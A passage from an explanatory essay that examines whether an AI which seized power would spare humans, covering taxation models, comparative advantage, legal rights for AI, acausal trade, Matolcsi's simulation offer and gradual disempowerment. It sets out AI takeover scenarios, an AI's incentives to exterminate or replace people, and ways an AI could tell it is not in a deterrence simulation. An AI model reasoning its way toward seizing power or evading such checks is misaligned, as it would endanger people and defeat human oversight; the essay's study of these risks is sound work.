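- they have no rival AI to escape to
- the AI is short-sighted

The worst outcome would be more likely than this suggests if a single AI took over. The first two conditions would then hold almost by definition, and people would depend entirely on the AI's patience.

### When patience would protect people

A made-up example shows how the AI's patience could protect people and when it would fail to. Suppose people produce one unit of goods per period if the AI takes nothing, and less as it takes more. If it takes a share t of their output, they produce 1 − t units and it collects t(1 − t). It collects the most, 0.25 units per period, by taking half.

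The AI could instead seize everything people own. Suppose this property is worth 1 unit and people produce nothing after losing it. With S = 1, T = 0.25 and s = 0, Thompson's inequality implies that the AI does at least as well by sparing people if its discount factor is at least 0.75. At exactly 0.75, an endless series of payments of 0.25 is worth 1, the same as the seizure.

In the example so far, the land lies idle once the people are gone. Suppose instead that machines on the same land would yield 0.4 per period. The AI would then get 1 instead of 0.25 in the first period and 0.4 instead of 0.25 in every later one, so it would always do better by replacing people than by taxing them. A more patient AI would gain even more from replacing them. With a discount factor of 0.99, taxing people is worth 25 and replacing them is worth 40.6.

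| What machines yield per period after the seizure | Discount factor at which sparing people pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 or more |
| 0.1 | About 0.83 or more |
| 0.2 | About 0.94 or more |
| 0.25 or more | None |

Thompson rules out the last row by assuming that the AI collects more in taxes than it would get after a seizure. His argument that a single all-powerful AI would spare people depends mostly on this assumption. It is reasonable if the AI still needs human workers, but the fear is about an AI that no longer needs them.

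Fast industrial growth could also make a patient AI behave like a short-sighted one. If its factories doubled every month, one unit of material seized now could become two by next month, so a unit of tax arriving next month would be worth only half a unit today. That discount factor of 0.5 is too low to protect people, even if the land would otherwise lie idle. No industry could keep doubling every month for long, but people would be in danger while it did.

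### Comparative advantage and the fate of horses

Thompson defends his assumption with comparative advantage, the idea that someone can gain by hiring a less capable worker if their own time is worth more elsewhere. Salib and Goldstein (2026) illustrate this in *AI Rights for Human Safety* with Alice, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees. Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300, so Alice hires her even though Alice is better at the job.

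An AI might hire people for the same reason. Salib and Goldstein imagine one whose goal is to find as many prime numbers as possible. Its robots could maintain its servers better than people could, but the chips controlling those robots could otherwise search for primes. The AI might do better to trade something, perhaps a vaccine formula, for human maintenance work. As it got better at finding primes, it would give up more of them by using its chips for anything else, so the gains from trade could grow.

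Whether trade works depends on what the AI is short of. People don't need advanced chips to live, so an AI that is short of chips can hire them without using up chips. But people do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to take over the world's power supply and let people starve. They suggest that a very capable AI might end the shortage by building fusion reactors. That would help if the AI wanted a limited amount of energy, but an AI that could always use more would still be short of it even with the sun's entire output.

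Keeping a person alive can easily take more resources than their work is worth. If a machine could do someone's job on one watt, while a human body uses 100, an AI short of energy would pay the person no more than one watt for the work, or 1 percent of what they need to stay alive. Someone with another source of food might still gain from the job, but nobody could live on it. Econlib, an economics website, makes the related point that comparative advantage implies both sides gain from trade but doesn't determine how they divide the gains.

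Comparative advantage is also only a reason to trade rather than leave each other alone. It doesn't show that trade is better than robbery, which would be an option for an AI that could take whatever it wanted.

Horses show what can happen to workers whose upkeep costs more than they produce. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares points out that the number of horses fell sharply after the car was invented. Horses could pull carts as well as before, but they needed food, stables and land. Many of the remaining horses are alive because people enjoy having them around. Cows are still useful, but Soares thinks their numbers might also collapse if people learn to grow meat in laboratories.

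Soares expects an AI to stop trading with people once it can rearrange their atoms into "an even better trading partner". In a footnote, he suggests the AI might build a drone that asks for no payment. This answers the claim that people will always have something to offer, because the AI would compare them with whatever else it could make from the same matter, energy and land.

The comparison with horses has limits because people, unlike horses, can learn a new trade, suggest other ways to be useful and negotiate over their pay. Salib and Goldstein think people might stay better than AI at some tasks for longer than many expect. Human hands might remain better suited to some delicate work, for example, or an AI trained on human writing might prefer to have people do certain things. This could help people through the first years of AI rule, though Salib and Goldstein think these advantages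 will probably run out.

Sparing people would also take so little of an AI's resources that even a small service from them might be reason enough to do it. Shulman suggests in the discussion beneath Soares's post that people might be valuable for trade or science. But that would be a reason to spare them only if the AI couldn't get the same thing with fewer resources. If it wanted to study human behaviour, it might need only recordings, or a few thousand people.

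Even an AI that needed human workers might not need many of them. Thompson's models treat humanity as a single producer, so they can't show which people the AI would keep alive. If it needed only 50 million technicians, less than 1 percent of the world's population, it could let everyone else die without losing anything it wanted. Such a takeover would not spare humanity as a whole, even though the AI would have a strong interest in keeping some people alive.

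### Ants and partnerships between species

People who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with humans often point out that humans don't trade with ants. In *We Don't Trade With Ants*, Katja Grace (2023) of the research group AI Impacts disputes the usual explanation for this. She argues that ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, repairing small cracks or chasing other insects away from crops. Humans can't get most of this work by force, since killing ants and taking their food wouldn't get it done.

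Grace estimates that a million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 if they accepted sugar. She would pay them $5 to make the job more attractive than foraging. A colony of meat ants can strip about 70 grams a day from a small animal's carcass, and she guesses that a small cafeteria drops about 50 grams of crumbs. The colony could therefore clean the floor for $5 a day, whereas light cleaning by people costs around $35 an hour.

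In her view, humans don't trade with ants because they can't communicate with them. Nobody can explain a job to an ant or promise it something in return, and an ant might not remember a deal for five minutes. An AI could communicate with people easily, even if they couldn't understand most of its ideas. Trade can be useful even if one side only agrees to move out of the way. If people could offer ants a plate of honey to leave a house, both sides would gain.

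This argument shows that a huge difference in intelligence doesn't by itself make trade impossible. But Grace accepts that at some point people will probably be less useful to AI than ants could be to people. Ants can get into places that humans can't, whereas an AI could build machines of any size. People's offer to move out of the way is also less valuable if they have nowhere else to go. An AI might pay people to leave one valley, but if it wanted the whole planet, it would still have to decide whether to house them.

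Some species cooperate despite large differences in strength. Salib and Goldstein mention small fish that swim safely into predators' mouths to eat the debris on their teeth. In Ethiopia, gelada monkeys let wolves wander among them, and the wolves leave the young monkeys alone, apparently because they catch rodents more easily near the troop. Humans could kill far more bees than they do, but need them to pollinate crops. Some ants protect aphids from predators and carry them to new feeding sites because the aphids produce a sugary liquid that the ants eat.

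One could argue from such cases that greater power doesn't make extermination more likely. An AI that found it easier to kill people would also find it easier to avoid them or think of ways to work with them. Many pairs of species, such as humans and plankton, mostly ignore each other.

But in each of these partnerships, the stronger animal can't easily replace what the weaker one provides. Ants can't make the aphids' liquid themselves, and predators can't make a replacement for cleaner fish. As an AI grew more capable, people would become easier for it to work with but also easier to replace. Evolution also had many generations to produce these partnerships, and we see only the species that survived. An AI that wanted the same land as people would be more like humans clearing forests, which has wiped out many plants and animals. Humans had nothing against most of those species but gained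 nothing by keeping them.

Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing people have but harms them as a side effect, for instance through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, and that they would be willing to pay more the worse the harm was. But if the AI is self-sufficient, it has no use for their goods or work, so they would have nothing to pay it with, however much they were willing to give up.

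### Legal rights for AI as a basis for peace

People might be able to make peace worthwhile before an AI becomes that powerful. Peter Salib is a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein is the philosopher whose bargaining model suggests why humans and AI might go to war. The two propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them, which corporations already have. The purpose is to protect humans, so the proposal doesn't depend on whether an AI is conscious. Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems a right to privacy, or rights to copy or improve themselves, because these could make AI more dangerous.

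Under current law, an AI is its developer's property. The developer can switch it off or retrain it if its goals turn out to be wrong. A capable AI that expects this has little to lose by rebelling, and people who expect it to rebel have reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein represent the conflict with invented payoffs:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI gets 5,000, humans get 0 |
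| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI gets 0, humans get 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and each get 1,000, though they would each get 3,000 if neither attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A contract not to attack would not solve the problem, because the winner of a war could ignore the courts. Promising never to delete an AI would not reliably solve it either. Such a promise only shifts value from people to the AI, so people would be tempted to break it later, and the AI would know that.

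Small trades are easier to enforce. An AI could invent a vaccine in return for computing power, and a court could order either side to provide what it owed. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, then 1,667 exchanges are worth 5,001, slightly more than a successful surprise attack. Each side would then do better to keep trading, as long as it expected the other to do the same.

Salib and Goldstein leave discounting out of this calculation and say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges are needed. But if each exchange counts for 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, less than the 5,000 from attacking. Their model also gives the attacker nothing beyond that initial 5,000. If an AI could use the land and power stations it captured to earn another 3 in each period, trade would never become the better choice. Machines create the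 same problem for Thompson's tax-collecting AI.

Some evidence suggests that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But the groups in each case needed roughly the same things to live, and neither could replace the other with machines.

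Even when both sides would gain more from trade than from war, one may attack because it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein therefore want governments to grant these rights early, before AI systems are dangerous. People could still force them to work for nothing at that point, so sharing the gains would mean giving up something people could have kept, which would show that the offer was sincere.

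The rights would matter only for AI systems of moderate power, which are strong enough to gain from attacking people but would still lose something in a war. Suppose a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning what was left. Each side would get 40 percent on average, so both would prefer a deal that gave them more. An AI that could win while losing almost nothing would have no such reason to make a deal. Salib and Goldstein write that if the first AI people consider for rights is already that strong, humans will die whether or not they grant it rights.

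Rights could also help a moderately strong AI become that strong, since it could spend its earnings on weapons or better chips. Salib and Goldstein would make its rights conditional on duties, such as reporting how it uses its computing power and not improving itself without human oversight. They also suggest that people could prepare to cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI attacked, which would hurt the AI badly but leave people with most of their ordinary computers. But both the duties and the threat work only while people can inspect an AI, fine it or destroy something it needs, and they could do none of these after a takeover.

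Legal rights might therefore make a takeover less likely, but they would do little to protect people after one. An AI that kept its promises only to avoid the consequences of breaking them would have no reason to keep them once it controlled the courts and could replace everything people sold it.

The law might last longer if AI systems still needed it to deal with one another. People could then hold property under AI courts without any political power, much as foreign companies and immigrants who can't vote do in the United States. Few governments tax these groups so heavily that their rights become worthless, because the governments would lose the benefits of doing business with them.

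However, rulers don't always protect a group that makes them richer. Salib and Goldstein quote the historian Pieter Emmer on the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the assets of merchants from families that had converted from Judaism and used the money to find more victims. Foreigners became reluctant to trade with Portuguese merchants because they couldn't recover a debt from someone in prison. This damaged the whole country's trade, but the king and nobles could do little to stop the persecution.

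## Whether distant or hypothetical parties could pay an AI to spare humans

After a takeover, people might have nothing to offer an AI, but someone else might offer it something it wants in exchange for sparing them. The offer could come from an alien civilisation that the AI meets as it spreads through space, or from a civilisation in another possible world, which the AI can never contact but might still cooperate with. It could also come from a civilisation that kept control of its own AI and simulates other AIs, rewarding those that spare their makers. An AI could accept any of these offers even if it had no interest in people.

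A sale to aliens is the easiest case to understand. Aliens who cared about other species might give the AI matter or territory in return for living humans. Suppose sparing humans takes a billionth of the AI's resources, which is at the high end of Christiano's and Greenblatt's estimates, and the aliens would give it 100 times as much, a ten-millionth, in return. The AI would break even if it thought it had a 1 percent chance of meeting such aliens.

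### Cooperation without contact

In an acausal trade, two parties that can't communicate each act on a prediction of what the other will do. For example, one party could be an AI that took over its world and values paperclips wherever they exist. The other could be humans in a different world who kept control and have an AI that does what they want. These humans might work out how the first AI would behave. If they predict that it would spare its humans in return, they fill a few of their own planets with paperclips. An AI that foresees this offer has a reason to spare people, although neither side ever sees whether the other kept the bargain.

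Whether such a trade makes sense depends on how an agent should choose when someone has predicted its choice. Philosophers study this with Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $1,000 in one box, and puts $1 million in another only if it expects you to leave the $1,000 behind. Causal decision theory counts only what your choice causes. The contents of the boxes are already fixed, so it recommends taking both. Evidential decision theory treats your choice as evidence of what the predictor did, so it recommends taking only the box that may hold the million. Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares developed, also recommends taking only that box. It compares what would happen if your way of deciding produced one answer or the other, both in you and in the predictor's model of you.

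With these sums, leaving the $1,000 behind earns more on average as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05 percent of the time. The predictor also doesn't have to know everything about you. Soares argues in *Notes on can you control the past* that a distant predictor who could never reproduce a whole person might still reproduce the procedure that person uses on a simple problem.

In evidential cooperation in large worlds, an agent cooperates because its own choice is evidence of what similar agents will choose. It doesn't need to predict any particular agent. The simplest case is a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of yourself. The copy will do whatever you do, so you do better by cooperating. A big enough universe contains many agents that reason alike, so an AI that decides to give other agents' goals a little weight gets evidence that similar agents elsewhere are doing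 the same for its goals. Its contribution could be to spare the humans on one planet.

An agent's own choice is weaker evidence about what other agents will choose when those agents differ from it. An AI that has just won total power might be able to infer a lot about other victorious AIs from its own choice, but very little about humans who kept control. Those other AIs might not care whether humans survive.

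### Simulation as a deterrent

Rolf Nelson proposed a more concrete scheme on a mailing list in 2007. He imagined a rogue AI about to turn the Earth into computers so that it could calculate some number to 400 decimal places. Someone could promise in advance that, if humans built a friendly AI instead, they would have the friendly AI recreate the rogue one and give the copy the same observations the original would have had. They would switch the copy off if it tried to destroy humanity and let it finish its calculation if it spared humanity. A real rogue AI that had read the promise couldn't be sure it wasn't the copy.

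Nelson gave a numerical example of the idea in *AIXI, draft 0.21* (2007), using a theoretical model of a perfectly calculating, reward-seeking AI. The AI gets a reward of 1 if it takes over and disregards people, and 0.999 if it takes over but leaves them reasonable autonomy. Alice and Bob toss a coin to decide who builds an AI. Alice would succeed in building a friendly one and Bob would build the dangerous one by mistake, but nobody knows which of them is competent. Alice has announced that if she wins, her friendly AI will run the dangerous one in a world that looks exactly as if Bob had won, and will shut it off unless it treats people well. The dangerous AI gets 0.999 for treating people well whoever won the toss, while for disregarding them it gets 1 if Bob won and nothing if Alice did. It should therefore treat them well if it thinks the chance that Alice won is above one in a thousand.

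Nelson thought the scheme was unlikely to work but worth pursuing, given what was at stake. His blog page *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007) lists several ways an AI could be "deterrence-proof". The AI might destroy the world before it thought about simulations. Its makers might have programmed it to assume that its world is real. It might create many copies of itself, or have a goal that explicitly concerns things outside any simulation. It might also refuse on principle to let anyone influence it through rewards or punishments. Nelson also pointed to a forerunner of the idea, a 2004 paper by the philosopher Adam Elga that considers a villain facing a similar threat. Elga concluded, with some discomfort, that the villain should let the threat deter him.

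Bostrom later discussed the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014) under the name "anthropic capture". An AI that thought it might be in a simulation could hold back because it feared what the simulators would do. This would work best on an AI whose goals needed only modest resources, because it would gain little by taking everything and could lose everything it wanted if somebody switched it off.

Soares objects to this kind of deterrence in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022). Creating copies of an AI in order to ruin their prospects if they disobey is a threat, and an agent that gives in to threats invites more of them. He expects a superintelligence to ignore the threat even if humans were foolish enough to carry it out.

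### Matolcsi's offer

Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes making the AI an offer instead of a threat. In his scenario, humans keep control of superintelligence, settle a large part of the universe, and use a small fraction of their resources to simulate societies that are about to build powerful AI. The simulations only have to fool an AI that has just become capable of taking over its world. If computer simulations can't do that, the humans could use real planets with fake stars overhead.

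When a misaligned AI takes over one of these worlds, the simulators watch what it does. They want it to prevent anyone from building other dangerous AI systems and otherwise leave people unharmed. Then, before it becomes intelligent enough to find out whether its world is a simulation, it must change its own code so that it and its successors will let humans live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. If it does all this, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it harms people or starts testing whether its world is real, they stop it and give it at most a computer to run on.

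An AI that has taken over the real world then has to consider whether it is in a simulation. If successful civilisations run many such simulations, most AIs with its observations are inside one. Sparing people loses it one planet if its world is real and gains it ten if its world is simulated, so it commits to leaving humans alone. Afterwards it can expand into space, and it will become steadily more confident that nobody is simulating anything so large, but by then the commitment is already built into it.

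Matolcsi would reduce the ten-planet reward in proportion to how many people the AI killed while seizing power. He would give only two planets if it left just a small free population, or if it killed everyone and ran copies of them as software. He would add as many as ten more for improvements to Earth that its inhabitants didn't mind. An AI that wanted only to survive could instead get guaranteed survival for handing power to a successor that shared human values, a 50 percent chance of survival for merely sparing people, and at most a 25 percent chance for doing neither.

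He accepts that ten planets may be too little if sparing people delays the AI's expansion, and would offer more to an AI that minded the delay. He thinks humans could easily set aside one ten-millionth of their resources for such payments, which is 500 times the share an AI would lose from a year's delay at Ord's rate.

The post is also meant to give a future AI evidence that people would do this. *Message to Any Future AI*, which builds on Nelson's scheme, addresses such an AI and argues that the AI is probably in a simulation that tests its benevolence. It adds that simulations may contain other simulations, so an AI that broke out of one couldn't be sure it had reached reality.

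### The odds at which sparing people pays

An illustration with made-up numbers shows how little the AI would have to believe. Let c be what it loses by sparing humans if its world is real, r the reward if it is in a simulation of Matolcsi's kind, and p the probability it gives to being in one. Both c and r are shares of what it could get by conquering the real universe. Sparing humans pays if:

p × r > (1 − p) × c

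If c is a billionth and r is a thousandth, the AI should spare humans when p is above about one in a million.

The result depends on c being small. If killing people would raise the AI's chance of winning power by one percentage point, c would be a hundredth, and the AI would have to be about 91 percent sure it was in a simulation before it spared them. Matolcsi accepts this. He doesn't expect that an AI in a hurry would destroy Papua New Guinea for no reason, but he thinks his offer wouldn't stop it from attacking the United States with nuclear weapons if that helped it win.

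The simulators also have to want people spared. Soares asks why they wouldn't reward an AI for achieving its own goals well, or for making corkscrews. If the AI thought there was a two-in-a-million chance of simulators who would reward mercy, and a 1.5-in-a-million chance of others who would reward the opposite equally, the difference would be too small to save anyone. Matolcsi replies that an AI asking who would simulate this moment in Earth's history would think first of Earth's descendants. Some of those might be AIs that had taken over, but he thinks humans would have at least as much reason to run the simulation.

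Finally, the AI must care about what it gets outside the simulation, be unable to tell whether it is in the simulation, and act on chances as small as one in a million. An AI that ignored probabilities below one in a thousand would take everything.

The number of simulations matters little by itself to an AI that multiplies probabilities by rewards, which would value a million simulations with a reward of ten planets each the same as one with a reward of ten million planets. Lucius Bushnaq, an AI researcher, pointed out in the comments on Matolcsi's post that a victorious AI could also run simulations, to reassure its younger self that it was safe to ignore humans. He thinks the two sides' simulations would cancel out and leave an ordinary bargain, in which humans can get a share of the future roughly equal to the chance they had of winning it. Matolcsi largely agrees, but would still run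 many simulations to persuade AIs that reason less consistently.

Seen as a trade between possible worlds, the same formula gives the price that successful humans would have to pay. Now p is the share of worlds in which they kept control, and r is the part of their resources they spend on the AI's goals:

| Share of worlds where humans keep control | What they must pay to cover a billionth |
|---|---|
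| One in ten | About nine billionths of their resources |
| One in a thousand | About a millionth |
| One in a million | About a thousandth |
| One in a billion | Practically everything |

Greenblatt guesses that evolved life controls about half of all resources and would often pay to save others. He thinks the trade would probably work even if the share were one in a thousand.

### Whether there would be enough buyers

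Soares's main point is that clever reasoners cooperate because others' actions depend on their choices, not out of fellow feeling. In Newcomb's problem, an AI that uses functional decision theory would leave the $1,000 only because the predictor's action depended on its choice. Otherwise, it would take both boxes. Soares thinks humans are likely to release an AI without being able to tell whether it would give them anything in return. Since their decision wouldn't depend on what the AI would do, it would gain nothing extra by rewarding them, and any payment for sparing humans would have to come from someone else.

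He doubts that humans in other branches of reality could pay an AI to spare humans in this one. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch. Someone can give humanity a 20 percent chance of success without believing that it succeeds in 20 percent of branches, because the outcome may already be almost fixed, even though nobody knows which way. If success would have taken 75 quantum coin tosses all landing the right way, the successful branches would have about one part in 40 billion trillion of the resources. Even if humans there gave up everything, they could hardly buy one star for humans in the other branches.

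Matolcsi and Greenblatt replied that such a small figure would make Soares's work pointless. Random events affect who falls ill or even who is born, and so how much safety research gets done. If all these events together could barely change humanity's chances, one more researcher would make almost no difference. Matolcsi suggested that Soares would do better to fight malaria. Soares answered that people should act as if they live in a world where their choices matter, because only in such a world can they make a difference. But he agreed that changes made 50 years ago would alter who was alive today and make success far more likely.

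Distant buyers help only if they are willing to save people they have less connection with. The earlier their history separated from ours, the more doomed worlds they would have to choose between. Matolcsi thinks that if we decide now to pay for others, our decision is evidence that more fortunate civilisations will pay for us. Soares compares this to a child who sees a firefighter rescue someone and claims part of the credit.

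The successful humans might also prefer to spend their resources on themselves. Soares guesses that one large flourishing universe is more than twice as good as two small ones. Recreating Earth where they already have power might also take fewer resources than paying an AI elsewhere to leave it alone. Matolcsi answers that only a minority would need to contribute to the payment. If eight billion people divided the universe equally, 80 of them could provide a hundred-millionth of it. He finds it odd to warn parents that AI will kill their children and then refuse to give up so little to prevent it.

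Wei Dai, who proposed a decision theory related to Soares's, doubts that anyone can make this commitment today, because people who had survived would no longer fear for their families and nothing would hold them to a promise they made when younger. Dai compares it to a child who vows to spend all his money on comic books when he grows up. Matolcsi thinks an adult might well honour such a vow if it took only a hundred-millionth of his money. Another reader added that a young AI wouldn't know whether humans would keep their word either. If it thought the chance was 50%, its expected payment would only halve.

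The buyers would also have to know what the AI wanted, which might be paperclips in some worlds and giant gold obelisks in others. Matolcsi suggests that successful humans could simulate how misaligned AIs come into being and pay each in proportion to how often its goals arise. He admits that some goals would be too cruel to pay for. An AI that wanted to do something terrible to people might refuse every acceptable substitute.

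### Whether an AI would accept the argument

Not every capable agent would find this reasoning persuasive. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper explains why he thinks their theory is wrong and why it has had little success in academic philosophy. An AI might also never have developed this way of reasoning. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* notes that an acausal decision theory can be best by its own standard without helping its users acquire resources, so competition wouldn't necessarily favour them.

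Simulations avoid much of this difficulty. An AI that follows causal decision theory would see no point in trading with a world it can't affect. But if it is unsure whether its own world is a simulation, it can reason that good behaviour might directly cause the simulators to reward it.

An AI might still refuse such an offer. Matolcsi expects that an AI too stubborn to consider that it might be in a simulation would usually fail to take over, but he notes that some very shrewd politicians would never act on an argument about simulations. Soares argues that an AI could recognise the real world by the vast computing power available in it, or by effects that are hard to fake, such as a stock market's reaction to superintelligent trading. These tests would work well against simulations run by present-day humans, but less reliably against those run by a civilisation with the resources of many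 galaxies, which could interfere with the AI's senses and even its thoughts.

Matolcsi's ethical rules would leave another gap. He wants the people in his simulations to be actors or to have no experiences, and every AI in them to end up glad that it existed. An AI that was permanently miserable could conclude that it was not in one of these simulations and was free to kill everyone.

### What the buyers would get

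Soares thinks that if anyone buys humans, it will probably be aliens who live near enough for the AI to meet. The AI could scan people's brains, kill them and store the data until a customer appeared. Kind aliens might then give the copies somewhere to live. But the highest bidder might not be kind, and some bidders might want humans only to alter them.

Matolcsi offers the AI eight more planets for keeping people alive than for keeping copies of them running as software. If the copies took almost no resources and living people took one planet, the AI would keep people alive only if it thought there was more than a one-in-nine chance that it was in his simulation. At 5 percent, it would keep the copies and use the Earth. Buyers who wanted living humans would have to offer enough more for them than for copies to change that choice.

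Soares and Matolcsi came closer to agreement after Matolcsi proposed a bet, to be judged by a panel. Soares had argued that distant simulators could never work out which civilisations had really existed, so they would waste their efforts on imaginary ones. He conceded that this was wrong while the two were settling the terms of the bet. Simulators could watch for a real civilisation about to release a dangerous AI and make their offer to that AI, and an AI that couldn't tell whether it was in this situation should accept.

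Soares still thinks aliens would gain nothing by using simulations, because any aliens powerful enough to deceive the AI could introduce themselves and buy its humans. He expects a takeover to end in oblivion for humans, or otherwise in something strange rather than pleasant. However, he now accepts that a share of aliens that is not vanishingly small would help humans as part of a mutual bargain. Matolcsi thinks the argument is strong enough that nobody should put the chance of AI killing literally everyone above 80 percent. He would also run simulations with no real aliens in them, to influence AIs that found no friendly aliens within reach.

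Habryka accepts that such trades could save some people, but he thinks they only multiply whatever success humans and similar species have elsewhere. If these species almost never kept control of their AI, there would be almost nobody to offer the trades.

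## Control lost gradually, and rapid change without loss of control

People could lose control to AI gradually, without any seizure of power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen even if every AI involved did exactly what its owner wanted. AI could also change the world quickly while people stay in charge.

### How institutions could stop needing people

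Kulveit and colleagues think markets, governments and cultures serve people mainly because they can't run without human participation. People also steer these systems on purpose when they vote or choose what to buy.

In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. People earn money by working and spend it on things they want, so companies make those things. If AI did the work, much less money would reach workers, and companies would have less reason to make anything for them. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move on to harder ones. The calculator did arithmetic, but someone still had to know what to calculate. An AI might do both. A company that required a person to approve every decision would then be slower than its competitors. The change could start before AI was good enough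 to do the work, since few people would spend years learning a skill that a machine might soon have.

Governments need people to pay taxes and serve in the army and police. Even a dictator depends on guards who could refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by taxes on AI companies to today's oil states, which can be less attentive to their citizens because they don't rely on them for revenue. If AI also ran the police and the army, the state could stop protests before they became a threat, without needing soldiers who could refuse to fire.

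Culture depends on people to pass it on, so an ideology that ruined its followers usually died out with them, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems could keep such an ideology going without any human followers. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early example in Sydney, an unstable and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and this text became training data for later models. Other companies' models could then adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage, but it spread partly because it was easy for models to reproduce.

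If people lost influence in one area, they would find it harder to keep in others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades, and favourable laws and attitudes then increase their profits. Attempts to fix one problem could make another worse. For example, a government could replace lost wages by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, but people would then depend on the government for their living, and it would no longer need their taxes.

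### Why people would survive at first

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable while their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. A made-up example shows how the first could lead to the second. People own 90 percent of the world's wealth, and their wealth grows by only 5 percent a year because they spend part of what they earn. AI-run businesses that effectively own themselves hold the other 10 percent, and their wealth grows by 10 percent a year because they reinvest everything.

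| | People's wealth compared with today | People's share of all wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 1 | 90 percent |
| After 50 years | 11 times as much | 47 percent |
| After 100 years | 131 times as much | 8 percent |

People are richer every year and nobody has robbed them, but the amount of land on Earth hasn't grown. If people and AI businesses spent the same fraction of their wealth on land, people would end up with 8 percent of it, which is less than their crops take up today. They might get by with better farming for a while, but their share would keep falling.

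People could also die if nobody maintained what they needed. Companies might stop running supply chains that served only humans, or a government might come to treat its citizens as a nuisance. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could plausibly end in extinction. They quote a 2024 estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch, who gave a 50 percent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and then die out from causes such as pollution, resource depletion and war. In most of these cases, he expected the last people to die in the 2040s. His estimate is one person's guess, and it requires AI-run industry to grow far faster than in the example above.

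A single AI that had taken over could protect everyone by giving up a tiny share of its resources. After a gradual loss of control, there might be nobody who could make that choice. A business that left land or energy for people would fall behind those that didn't, just as an AI would if it paused its expansion while racing rivals. So although nobody would have to die in a seizure of power, it is less reassuring here that people could be kept alive with so few resources.

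The two outcomes can also be hard to tell apart at the end. If AI systems that no human group controlled came to hold effectively all power, that would be a takeover in the broad sense, however slowly it happened. But Greenblatt's narrower definition excludes power that AI systems gain through honest trade, so his estimate of the chance of extinction doesn't cover most of the futures that worry Kulveit and colleagues.

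### Whether owners and voters could stop it

One objection is that people would hold power for most of this process and could use it. Shareholders own the AI companies, and voters can elect governments that tax or ban what they dislike. Opposition to AI has already had some effect. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a report in The Economist that local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

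Kulveit and colleagues reply that people might not much want to stop while stopping was still easy. In one economic simulation they cite, wages rise at first as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it can do all of them. Workers would be doing well when they had the most power to object. Any country that held back might also become poorer and weaker than its rivals, so the strongest countries could be those whose people had the least say.

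Handing work over to AI would become harder to reverse with time. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, compares future dependence on AI to present dependence on the power grid, which nobody can switch off without immense disruption. People would also lose the skills they needed to do the work themselves.

Owning shares might not help much either. Kulveit and colleagues mention the English landed aristocracy, which started from a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. The comparison is partly reassuring, since the aristocrats lost influence but mostly kept their lives. But the entrepreneurs who replaced them were also people and, unlike AI systems, needed food and farmland themselves.

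The cancelled data centres show that voters can resist something they can see. A data centre is a large building with a planned location, so its neighbours can oppose it before anyone builds it, but nobody holds a vote when a manager starts accepting whatever an AI recommends. People could still stop a gradual loss of control, but they would have to act in many countries at once, and while AI was still making most people better off. Kulveit and colleagues believe it is possible to intervene now, though they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing it.

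### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to stay in control. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), explains that AI does good or harm when people put it to use, which can be long after its invention. This gives companies, courts and governments many chances to decide what happens.

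In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan divides the development and adoption of AI into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into a product, such as an AI code editor. Early users learn what they can do with it, such as make simple apps for themselves. Finally, organisations and laws adapt to it. Each stage has its own speed limit, and a more capable model mainly speeds up the first. As an example of slow adaptation, air traffic control still uses mid-20th-century technology, although better equipment exists and the delay is known to be expensive.

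People also don't always use the AI they have access to. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. About 12 percent of American doctors in a 2024 survey had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent the year before. These figures show that a product can reach hundreds of millions of people well before it changes how they work, though both are now old, and use of a new technology can grow quickly after a slow start.

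Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that greater intelligence would bring decisive power. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their argument that the word "superintelligence" blurs the difference between how capable a system is and how much power it has. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to keep most control, and more and more jobs to consist of directing and checking AI.

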